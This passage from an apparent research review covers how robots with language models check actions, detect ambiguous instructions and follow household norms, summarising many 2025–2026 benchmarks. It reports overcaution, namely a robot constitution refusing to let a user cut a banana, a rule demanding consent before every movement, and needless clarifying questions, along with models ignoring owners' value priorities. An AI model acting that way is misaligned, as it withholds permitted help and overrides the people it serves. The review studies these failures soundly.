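A robot can also reject a bad request before it computes any movement. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow their language model to act only by filling in requests whose fields each take a fixed type of value. A request to pour must specify a target container, a tilt angle and a duration. A program checks that all the fields are present and of the right type, that the angle and duration are within set bounds, and that the container is in the robot's current map.

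A valid request triggers a ready-made sequence of motions. The planner checks the full path against the map for collisions and positions the arm can't reach, and only a path that passes goes to the robot. If the instruction is "pour the coffee into the cup" and there are two cups, the model can look at the map or ask the user, but it can't request any movement. If it's still unclear which cup the user meant, the robot stops.

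Over four pouring tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a fixed script and 47.5% for the same language model without a set order of steps. This is good evidence for combining a language model with a set order of steps, but little evidence about the checks, because the language-model comparison kept them too. In later tests that also kept the checks, success fell to 25.0% without automatic retries and to 40.0% when the arm did not return to a safe position between stages.

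In another task, the robot put fruit in a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, it misjudged the position of the fruit near the edge of the camera's view and hit something while reaching for it. The path had passed the collision check because it was clear on the map.

Typed requests also catch only the errors that their fields can express. A request to put "bowl_2" in the microwave can have every field filled in correctly even if the bowl is metal. Designers can add a field for material, but they have to think of it first, and the robot has to fill it in correctly.

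Other systems apply broader checks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a system that checks proposed actions against rules about their order and timing, blocks violations and prompts the planner to try again. *LEASH* (2026) puts separate gates at the task, the action and the final commitment to act. Its gates use a decision model, which can consider hazards that a fixed form would leave out, but the outcome then depends again on a model's judgement.

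### Missing limits, wrong labels and unwanted rules

A controller can enforce its limits exactly and still let the robot do damage, because the list of limits depends on what the map records. If the system labels the laptop as a tray, or doesn't know that the cup is full, it may leave out the limit that protects the laptop. Brunke and colleagues also assume that nothing moves except what the robot is carrying, so the filter won't protect a laptop that someone puts down after the robot makes its map.

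Adding more rules reduces the chance of missing a danger but also blocks more of what people want. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system correctly allowed a user to cut a banana and refused to allow using a knife on a hand. Another time, it refused to allow cutting the banana because it had a rule against cutting fragile things. One of their generated constitutions includes the rule "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot that took this literally would have to ask before every movement.

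An unnecessary limit on carrying water may force a short detour, while a missing one may ruin a laptop, so it is safer that GPT-4o tends to list too many constraints rather than too few. But the filter changes only the current movement and doesn't plan a detour, so a cup heading straight for the middle of the laptop will slow down and stop at the edge until the user or a planner sends it another way. If there are many unnecessary limits, there may be no way around them.

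A household also needs a way to change a rule that doesn't fit. Some microwaves come with a safe metal rack, which a blanket ban on metal would stop the robot from using. If the user could lift the ban by repeating the request, the ban would no longer protect someone who was mistaken about the bowl. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit a constitution before the robot uses it, which would let the owner add an exception for the rack and keep the ban on other metal.

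## Whether systems can tell that an instruction is ambiguous

To ask questions selectively, a robot needs some sign that an instruction has left something out, whereas a ban on heating metal works even if the robot hasn't noticed that there are two bowls. Researchers disagree about whether current models provide such a sign. Ren and colleagues treat a language model's scores as usable once they are calibrated. *AmbiK* concludes that such scores are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* argues against using the model's confidence at all, since a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction and uncertain about a clear one.

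A robot can make three errors when an instruction may be ambiguous. If there are two bowls on the counter and it heats one without asking, it has missed an ambiguity. If there is only one bowl and it asks which to use, the question is needless. If there are two bowls and it asks how hot the soup should be, it has noticed that something is missing but asked the wrong question. A low rate of missed ambiguities means little without the rate of needless questions, and vice versa, because a robot can eliminate the first error by always asking and the second by never asking.

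### Where a signal could come from

KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' planner, treats an instruction as ambiguous when two or more options score highly enough to stay in the prediction set. This fails if the model routinely puts nearly all its confidence in one option, which *AmbiK* reports for GPT models in particular. Calibration can't fix this, because a lower threshold adds unlikely options for clear and ambiguous requests alike.

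*CLARA* (2023, not the 2026 system of the same name) instead gives the model the same request with the scene description in different orders, and treats differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. A model with no reason to prefer either bowl may pick whichever is listed first, so reordering the list can change its answer. But if it picks the plastic bowl every time because that is the more familiar choice, its answers agree and the method misses the ambiguity.

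*CLARA* sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, so its tests cover both missed ambiguities and needless questions. Its dataset has 1,639 household tasks, 636 of them labelled ambiguous. *AmbiK* criticizes that label for covering requests like "cook something delicious", which a robot could satisfy in many ways without asking anyone.

The most direct method is to ask the model whether it is certain what the instruction means. This takes one extra line in a prompt, but many models give much the same answer whatever the instruction. Another approach uses visual evidence to find the objects that fit the description, then judges whether the description identifies just one of them. It fails when the camera or the object detector misses a matching object.

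### Kitchen tasks that differ by a word

*AmbiK* has 1,000 pairs of text-only kitchen tasks. The two tasks in a pair share a scene, which lists about 23 objects on average, and their wording differs as little as possible. In one pair, the first task is to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the second says only "a mug", though the kitchen also has a glass one. The missing detail is a preference in 42% of pairs, common sense in 42.5% and a matter of safety in 15.5%. The robot should ask only about preferences, and asking about safety counts as an error.

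The tests compared KnowNo with two other conformal methods. LAP multiplies KnowNo's scores by an estimate of whether the action is possible. LofreeCP ignores the model's internal scores and relies largely on how often an answer recurs when the model responds repeatedly. All three used 100 calibration tasks and a target of 80%. They asked for help in these shares of tasks:

| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
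|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |

A good detector would have a high figure under "Preference" and low figures everywhere else. None of these comes close, and LofreeCP asked about preferences less often than about clear tasks.

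In the self-report method, the model named one action and labelled it certain or uncertain. GPT-4 was certain about the clear task and uncertain about the ambiguous one in only 3% of pairs. Llama-2-7B did best, at 17%. The paper still rates self-report above the conformal methods because its answers contained more of the keywords expected in the intended action. This shows that the model was better at guessing the intended action, but not that it could tell when an instruction was ambiguous.

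The case against calibrated scores is weaker than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues' robot also asks when no option passes the threshold, whereas *AmbiK* counts it as asking only when two or more do. With GPT-4, KnowNo's sets contained 9% of the expected keywords on clear tasks, despite the 80% target. The target applies to whole options, not keywords, but such a wide gap suggests that the options or the calibration were faulty even when the task was unambiguous. *AmbiK* also reports that KnowNo with GPT-3.5 told 27% of pairs apart but never asked. These results are inconsistent, because the paper's definition of telling a pair apart requires sets of two or more options, which it counts as asking.

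The same test setup with GPT-3.5 gave results close to the original ones on Ren and colleagues' own kitchen requests, with 79% success and questions in 85% of cases. By *AmbiK*'s count, only 170 of those 300 requests are ambiguous, so more than a quarter of all the requests must have led to a needless question.

### Counting the objects that fit

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* uses scans of real rooms instead of lists of objects. Its dataset, Ambi3D, has 22,081 instructions for 703 scenes, and just over half of them are ambiguous. Some refer to "the chair" in a room with several. Others use vague adjectives ("the nice book"), depend on where the speaker is standing ("to the left of the table"), or have an unclear verb. To make ambiguity harder to detect from the wording alone, people also wrote clear instructions that look ambiguous, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a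 room with several chairs.

The paper's remedy, AmbiVer, starts from a video of the room:

1. It splits the instruction into an action, a target, and any attributes and relations.
2. It picks about 100 varied frames and runs an object detector on each to find the target.
3. It traces a line from the camera through each detection, and merges detections of similar size whose lines pass within 30 cm of each other. Ten views of one cup should then count as one cup.
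4. It gives a vision-language model the best picture of each candidate, up to a maximum of six, along with a map of the room from above. The model decides whether the instruction is ambiguous and can write a question for the user.

Without the merging step, AmbiVer's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%, because several views of one object looked like several objects. With no images, accuracy fell to 54.0%.

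The next table compares AmbiVer with existing models not trained on Ambi3D. The first column of results combines the published scores for the four kinds of ambiguity, weighted by how common each is.

| System | Ambiguous instructions flagged | Clear instructions passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3% | 98% | 48% |
| LLaVA-Video | 92% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37% | 78% | 57% |
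| LLaVA-3D | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| AmbiVer | 65% | 68% | 66% |

One of the first two models labels almost every instruction clear, and the other labels almost every instruction ambiguous. AmbiVer is the most balanced. Collecting visual evidence probably helps, since AmbiVer's judge is also a Qwen3-VL model and AmbiVer scored nine points higher than Qwen3-VL alone. AmbiVer also did best on 2,079 instructions for seven scenes from another collection, with 71.5% accuracy compared with 64.1% for the next best system.

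Even so, the system missed about a third of the ambiguous instructions and flagged about a third of the clear ones as ambiguous. It caught 88% of the vague adjectives but only 54% of the cases like the two bowls, where several objects of the same kind are present. The second result is disappointing for a system that works by counting objects. A word like "nice" is a sign of ambiguity in any room, but the system can count a second bowl only if the detector finds it and the merging step keeps it separate from the first.

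Training on Ambi3D made a much larger difference. The existing models then reached between 77% and 83% on rooms held back for testing, and AmbiVer reached 85%, presumably also after training. The models may have become better at judging rooms, or they may have learned the style of the instructions. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic ambiguous instructions from fixed prompts that banned distinguishing details, so models could well recognize them by their style.

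### Asking about almost everything

A robot that is bad at detecting ambiguity can still do well on tasks if it asks questions often enough. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) presents AmbResVLM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to list the objects an instruction requires, decide whether the instruction is ambiguous in the current image, ask a question if it is, and locate the right object after the answer.

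On photographs of a real office and kitchen, AmbResVLM flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. Half the instructions in the dataset are ambiguous, so a system that flagged every instruction would catch all the ambiguous ones and be right 50% of the time. The published figures imply that AmbResVLM flagged roughly 85% of the clear instructions, slightly more than the 78% it flagged of the ambiguous ones. KnowNo did no better on the same photographs, even though it received a correct list of the objects. Chisari and colleagues note that all their systems lean towards asking when in doubt, but on these photographs that doubt seems to have been largely unrelated to whether the instruction was ambiguous.

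The robot results look very different. Across three tasks with a real arm, average success rose from 69.6% with the comparison system to 97.1% with AmbResVLM. Each task had four conditions with 20 attempts each. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from the condition in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup when the blue one was also on the table. In that condition, the comparison system succeeded in 0%, 0% and 30% of attempts on the three tasks, and AmbResVLM in 95%, 100% and 95%. The comparison system could not use words to choose between two cups, so it kept taking the one from the demonstrations. When the objects were distinct, the two systems performed almost equally well.

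The experiment is good evidence that a robot should be able to act on an answer. It is much weaker evidence about when to ask, because a robot that asked before every task could have done just as well.

### Questions that a robot should decline

Abstention is a simpler skill than clarification, because the agent only has to recognise that it can't give a good answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* tests this skill with questions about a home. Fifty people without relevant expertise watched videos filmed from an agent's viewpoint and wrote 500 questions. The researchers judged that 32.4% of the questions lacked the context needed for an answer. Annotators then rewrote clear questions from an existing dataset into 1,636 that an agent should decline to answer, and the benchmark pairs these with 1,636 answerable ones.

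The shares that models and people correctly declined were:

| Why the agent should decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the description | 4.4% | 3.7% | 88.6% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | 15.1% | 13.4% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | 39.7% | 13.2% | 94.2% |
| The agent would have to open or move something | 60.9% | 25.1% | 98.7% |
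| The information isn't available | 86.3% | 51.9% | 99.1% |
| All questions of these kinds | 42.8% | 22.2% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result of the six models. About 92% of its refusals were justified, but it missed most of the cases where it should have declined. The models did worst on the kind of ambiguity in the two-bowls example. When there were several white cabinets and the question was "What is on the white cabinet?", they almost always answered anyway.

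These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Part of the problem also seems to be that models tend to answer rather than decline. A prompt about abstaining raised the share that one small model declined from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the model also began to decline many clear questions, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Longer reasoning did not help either. With it, the share that the largest Qwen3-VL model in the comparison declined fell from 31.3% to 21.7%.

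Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 60% to 87%, but almost all of this gain came from cues in the wording, such as the word "who". Training with random images still gave 86%, training on the text alone gave 87%, and a simple word-frequency classifier reached 86%. The improvement after training on Ambi3D could have a similar cause.

Ambiguity also affected agents that could move around. When the researchers made the questions ambiguous but kept the same target objects, the share of searches that reached the target fell from 77% to 61%, and the agent processed about 40% more images. In some searches the agent stopped too early, and in others it wandered through the house. A robot that fails to notice an ambiguity may therefore waste the user's time even when it does no damage.

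### Arms that move without a task

A planner can write a question instead of an action, but a VLA outputs movements, so it needs at least to hold still when it has nothing sensible to do. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six trained models do this in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks.

When the instruction was empty, all six models moved the arm in all 200 episodes, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The instruction "do something" had a similar effect, and π0.5 completed a task in 90.0% of episodes. Each model completed some tasks more often than others, such as putting the bowl on the plate.

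In two versions of GR00T N1.7, the instruction influenced which task the arm did but not whether it moved. When the instruction named a feasible task, the two versions carried it out in 92% and 96% of episodes. When the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", neither version ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. This is probably because every training demonstration pairs an instruction with movement, and some datasets remove the moments when the robot is still.

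Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They added "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. No model held still, and one of them, SmolVLA, almost stopped following ordinary instructions, with its success rate dropping from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- They compared the first movements that the model planned with and without the instruction, and held the arm still if the difference was no larger than the model's usual random variation. This worked well for five models. With π0.5 it blocked 22% of ordinary instructions and let through 34% of attempts with the meaningless instruction "xxx".
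- They trained GR00T N1.7 on examples in which the right response to an empty or meaningless instruction was to stay still. The arm then completed no tasks on such inputs, though it often drifted. It still started every time when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

The extra training taught the model what a non-instruction looks like, much as the question-answering models had learned to treat certain words as suspect. Comparing movements has a similar limit. "Put the bowl in the microwave" clearly changes how the arm moves, so the instruction would presumably pass the check even with two bowls on the counter.

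The study is indirect evidence about ambiguity because it used one simulated kitchen and included no instructions with two equally good targets. But a model that never stays still can't pause for an answer, so another component has to stop it, as the dialogue model does in Lin and colleagues' system.

### What the labels record

The benchmarks differ in which errors they measure and in who decided that an instruction was ambiguous:

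| Source | Missed ambiguity | Needless question | Wrong question | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AmbiK* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Language models wrote the tasks, and three team members checked them |
| *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* | Yes | Yes | No | Three trained annotators had to agree |
| Chisari and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | An automated process generated the ambiguous cases |
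| *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* | Yes | Yes, as needless refusals | No | Annotators rewrote clear questions, and people attempted the test |
| Jang and colleagues | Only for empty, meaningless or impossible instructions | No | No | The researchers wrote the instructions |

Most of these labels record an ambiguity that somebody introduced on purpose. In *AmbiK*, deleting "ceramic" makes the request for coffee ambiguous, whether or not anyone in the household cares which mug they get. Ambi3D's labels are closer to ordinary judgement, but the annotators followed a manual, and the dataset keeps only instructions on which all three agreed. This leaves out the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for a robot as well. People who took the abstention test declined 75% of the questions about taste, so even people don't fully agree with how the benchmark classifies them. Mohanty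 and colleagues' block-building data come closest to recording what people find unclear in practice.

About half the cases in the balanced benchmarks are ambiguous, which is much higher than the likely rate in a home. *AmbiK* cites an estimate that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. If 11% of instructions needed a clarifying question, a robot with AmbiVer's error rates would ask one for roughly 36% of instructions, and four in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

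Asking the wrong question is the least studied of the three errors. A system that flags "put the bowl in the microwave" as ambiguous and then asks how hot the soup should be gets a full score on Ambi3D. *AmbiK* supplies a suitable question for every ambiguous task but doesn't score the questions that systems ask. It compares the options in a prediction set with the objects that a person might hesitate between, and no method reached 20% overlap. Chisari and colleagues test whether a system identifies the right objects after it receives an answer. On their photographs, AmbResVLM did so in 75% of cases, and a version without fine-tuning did so in 80%.

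### Which view the evidence favours

These results are evidence against relying on a model's unaided confidence, at least for the models tested. If a robot asks whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, a poor confidence signal leads to needless questions even when the threshold is calibrated. Calculating how useful an answer would be has the same problem, because the calculation starts from the robot's belief about what the user might mean.

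Liang and colleagues' direct method, which did well on text requests, is the best evidence that systems can detect ambiguity. Unlike the methods in *AmbiK*, it was given explained examples. Running it on *AmbiK*'s pairs would be an easy way to find out whether it did well because of the explanations or because its requests were easier. For robots that have to find the objects themselves, AmbiVer's results suggest that an explicit count is useful, though it is not yet accurate enough to be the only basis for interrupting someone.

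Training robots to ask questions has improved the detection of ambiguity the most, but there is little evidence that the gains come from looking at the scene. Filling in details from common sense works well when a wrong guess would do little harm, but the robot still has to detect when a second reading is nearly as likely as the first. These results most strongly support fixed limits, such as a ban on heating metal, because they apply even when the robot doesn't notice that a request is ambiguous.

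A more decisive test would put the same instruction in two scenes, one with a single bowl and one with two, so that the robot could not tell from the wording alone whether the instruction was ambiguous. The instructions would come from people who wanted something done. Several other people would say whether they would ask a question and what they would ask, and the test would keep the cases on which they disagreed. It would then score the robot's question by whether the answer led to the right action. Some scenes should also include a bowl like Anna's, where nothing in view suggests a need to ask.

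## Whether inferred constraints match what people expect

A robot can't tell from looking at a clean plastic bowl that Anna wants people to ask before borrowing it. It might still leave the bowl alone, or ask her, if it had information about what flatmates usually expect of one another. Many designs rely on a language model for that information, so it matters how closely the model's judgements of acceptable behaviour match people's.

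Models are very good at predicting how people would judge an action on average. To match what people expect, a robot also has to identify the norm that applies in the scene, act on it when nobody has mentioned it, and cope when people disagree. Models are much less reliable at these tasks.

### Predicting the average judgement

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They recruited 555 people from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The language models had to estimate the average rating that people in the United States would give.

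For both people and models, the measure of error was

error = average of |rating − group average|, over the scenarios rated.

| Model | Error | People with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the people were giving their own opinions, not trying to predict the average. Suppose four people rate borrowing a flatmate's bowl at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has an error of 0, while the people have errors of 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their errors reflect differences of opinion rather than mistakes, and any of them might have guessed the average correctly if asked.

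Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more a person's estimate of a shared standard than a personal preference, and they suggest giving people the prediction task in future work. Their reply is probably partly right, but rating and predicting are still different tasks. Until people are given the prediction task, the comparison can't show that models understand norms better than people do.

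The correlation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how individuals did. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's explained 91%. Both models have clearly learned a great deal about what Americans consider appropriate.

The models shared some errors, however. Three of the four thought reading in church much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people pictured hymn books and scripture. All four were too strict about mumbling at the movies, a fairly considerate way to talk there, and too lenient about kissing. The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same scenario, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. A robot that checks one model's judgement against another's would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the errors were independent.

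### Picking the norm that applies

The phrase "read in church" names both the behaviour and the setting, but a robot in a kitchen has to work out which of the many things it knows about kitchens is relevant. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests in which a norm indicates which object the speaker means. For example, someone who asks for a mug when there is one clean mug and two used ones probably wants the clean one, but if they are clearing up after a party, they probably want the used ones.

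The researchers wrote 120 such scenes as short texts, each with five to seven objects, and decided in advance which object the norm pointed to. They then asked 210 people which object the speaker meant, with 9 or 10 answering each question. People could choose more than one object.

In only 51 of the 120 scenes did the expected object get the most votes or tie for the most. Abrams and colleagues kept those 51 and dropped the rest. Even in the scenes they kept, people often disagreed with them, as these five of the nine categories show:

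| Norm | Chose only the expected object | Chose it along with others | Did not choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't clear away things in use | 64.7% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Serve with clean items | 58.6% | 33.1% | 8.3% |
| When cleaning, clean what is dirty | 48.9% | 34.1% | 17.0% |
| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 37.1% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| In a library, pick up dirty items before books | 31.1% | 40.0% | 28.9% |

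Across all nine categories, exactly half the answers named only the expected object. That figure probably overstates agreement, because the researchers had already removed the scenes where answers matched their expectation least often. Even people who study norms evidently find it hard to predict which norm others will apply.

The researchers tested twelve language models on 9,000 scenes made by varying the original 51. The best model, GPT-4.1, chose the expected object in 57.0% of them, and the average was 44.2%. Many of the models were small and all are now old, so current ones would probably score higher.

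Adding a list of the relevant norms to a formal description of the scene raised GPT-4.1's score from 59.6% to 99.6%, and the average across models from 44.1% to 70.5%. So most of the models could apply a norm they had been given, but often failed to come up with it themselves.

GPT-4.1's near-perfect score also shows the danger of treating a written norm as the right answer. The score measures agreement with the researchers' rules, which the model followed far more consistently than the participants did. A robot with that score would confidently hand over one object in scenes where half the participants' answers included a different one. Some participants may have thought either mug would do, which would make the robot's choice harmless. Others may have read the situation differently, and the robot would have no way to tell.

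### Following a norm that nobody has mentioned

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a norm changes a planner's actions while the planner is working on another task. It uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In one task, the agent has to reach a rubbish bin across the road, and it can get there either by walking straight over or by using the crossing. The instruction mentions only the bin, and the crossing is visible in the image.

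The planner sees an image of the scene from the agent's viewpoint and a second image with the objects numbered. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as taking an object, waiting, or speaking to someone. It has up to three rounds, with a new image after each. Separate checks measure whether it reached the goal (G in the earlier notation) and whether it followed the norm along the way (C). A planner that describes the norm correctly but breaks it gets no credit.

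GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene three times, once with an instruction that gave only the goal, once with a broad reminder added, such as "please follow traffic rules", and once with the rule stated. With the goal alone, the planners reached it in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials (779 of 1,650), they reached the goal but broke the norm.

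The share of trials in which the planners followed the norm was:

| Norm | Goal only | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Don't touch a friend's things without permission | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Return a shared mop after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
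| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Use the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

For a friend's belongings, a reminder was nearly enough and the explicit rule always worked, which is encouraging for Anna. Mops and dishes are different because the norm applies after the goal has been reached, when the planner may already treat the task as finished. A robot that heats soup in Anna's bowl could likewise leave the bowl dirty in the sink. At the road, even the explicit rule made almost no difference, so the planner presumably had trouble turning the rule into a route.

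Following the norm while also reaching the goal is harder than following the norm alone. The planners did both in 20.3% of trials when given only the goal, 34.5% with a reminder and 50.6% with the rule. In one task, a lost agent has to ask someone for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule in that task raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planners also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

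Zhao and colleagues used a separate classifier to sort the failures. Planners failed because they did not recognise the norm in 47.3% of all trials when given only the goal, and in 12.5% when the rule was also stated. Failures in which the planner gave up the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Once planners know the rule, many of their remaining mistakes are in reconciling it with the task.

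### General rules and facts about the scene

If planners often fail to recognise a norm, a designer could supply more norms or point out more of the scene. Zhao and colleagues compared these remedies with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner throughout:

| Added to the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
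| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the scene was nearly as effective as stating the rule in getting the planner to follow the norm. The road description included a marked crossing visible between the agent and the destination but no instruction to use it, so Gemini must have inferred that part. The model evidently already encoded the norm but had not connected it with the image.

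However, people who knew the norm wrote the descriptions, and they picked out the few facts that mattered from everything in the scene. Some descriptions also hinted at the norm itself. The one for private rooms came close to stating it, because it included an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door was open. The 67.1% therefore shows how well a planner can do when people have already identified much of what matters.

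The poor result for retrieved norms is also uncertain, because the search took five entries from a database of more than 150,000 and nobody checked whether they were relevant. A better search might have helped more, but the system would again have to identify what matters in the scene before it could search for the right norms.

The small trained model is a more realistic remedy because it works from the image and the goal without human help. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints raised the planner's compliance to 50.2%. When the researchers withheld the image from the small model, the planner followed the norm in 36.7% of scenes and also reached the goal in only 15.8%, so the hints depended on what was in view. Even with the image, the planner rarely did both in some tasks, succeeding in only 16% of scenes with private rooms, for example.

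### Learning a household's own rules

Anna's rule may apply only in her flat, so a robot's training data may not cover it. The robot has to learn the rule from the people who live there, or someone has to explain it.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well models learn such rules by watching. A newcomer with errands to complete joins five to nine other agents on a grid that represents a place such as a café. Everyone is subject to a hidden norm, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. The 50 norms were chosen to be arbitrary so that a model can't just recall them. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see.

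After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and uses that belief in new situations. Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working the norm out. People reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best performance for each norm, so it is a poor measure of how a typical person would do.

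The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this rule, but revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

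A robot that learned in this way could watch three flatmates ask Anna for her bowl and still take it without asking. It would learn the rule only if Anna found out and complained. *NormGym* makes learning from penalties easier than it would be in a real home, because its penalties are public, immediate and never mistaken. Training has helped only a little so far. The best of four training methods raised a small model's success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still learned little from what others did.

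The robot does much better when it is told the rule. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates six weeks of household life in which a model controls a robot that talks, fetches things and remembers earlier days. The robot is given the household's rules in advance. One rule bans speakers after 10 p.m. but allows a muted television with captions. If a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot passes by turning on the television without sound. It fails if it breaks the rule or refuses the request.

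One of the six weeks follows a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year, with rules such as serving elders before children. GPT-6 Astra passed 85% of the 100 episodes, Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 87%, and open models ranged from 27% to 72%. To test whether the models were following the stated rules or relying on what they already knew about Korean customs, the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that children came first. Models that had passed under the original rule also passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases.

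That is strong evidence that recent models can follow an unusual household rule, at least in the kinds of situation the test covers. The researchers work for companies that make robots and games, but the check is simple enough for others to repeat. This ability doesn't help with rules that nobody thinks to write down, and people tend to notice their own customs only when a visitor breaks one.

### When people disagree

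A robot may behave wrongly even if its model predicts the average rating perfectly. An average of 5 for borrowing a bowl could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the flatmates don't mind and the other half are furious. The robot could borrow the bowl freely in the first household but should ask in the second. It would need to predict the spread of opinion, and preferably who holds which view. Opinion was also divided in the tidying survey, where even typical placements displeased about a third of the annotators.

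Recent models do worse when a request affects several people than when they have to follow a stated rule. In the *LUDIUS* week on requests that affect more than one person, GPT-6 Astra did best at 77%, and every frontier model scored lower than it did in any other week. In one kind of episode, a resident asks for air conditioning while another, who has a cold and has asked for none, is sitting in the living room. A good response is to offer to cool the first resident's own room. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring easier but leaves out cases where reasonable people would disagree about what the robot should do.

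*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) does not assume that there is one right answer, so its first test only records which values a model tends to favour. It uses 8,707 generated household images, each with several actions that a robot might take next. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying. The robot could mop the floor, which puts safety first, or comfort her. The ten models tested, mostly small ones used in robotics, tended to choose actions that served safety or fitted in with people's routines, and seldom chose those that protected privacy.

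This wouldn't matter much if owners could change the models' priorities, so the researchers told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action in 65.3% to 79.7% of cases when that value matched their usual choice, but in 13.4% to 24.6% when it conflicted. Picking at random would have scored about 20%.

Even when the models correctly identified which value an action served, they followed a conflicting instruction in only 15.9% to 29.3% of cases, so misunderstanding the options doesn't fully explain their failures. A robot using such a model might keep tidying the letters on a desk after its owner told it to put privacy first. Larger models might obey more often. Training on similar scenes raised one small model's score on conflicting instructions from 18.0% to 77.8%.

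No residents took part in the test, which is an important gap. Han and colleagues based their characters on survey respondents from 64 countries, but language models wrote the scenes, the actions and the characters' reactions. The researchers checked samples of this material for quality. The test can show that a model ignores an instruction about values, but not how often real household members would disagree or what compromises they would accept.

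### Knowing, noticing and giving weight

Models predict Americans' average judgements very accurately, yet planners follow ordinary norms in only a quarter of trials. The simplest explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. A planner can have learned a norm but fail to recognise that it applies, or recognise that it applies but give it too little weight to change the plan.

Gemini 3 Pro improved from 21.6% to 67.1% when it received a description of the scene, which is the clearest evidence that knowing a norm is separate from noticing that it applies. The planner, the scenes and the norms stayed the same, and the description didn't state the norm. GPT-4.1's improvement with a list of norms has a similar explanation, although the model may also have learned from the list which of several reasonable norms the researchers preferred.

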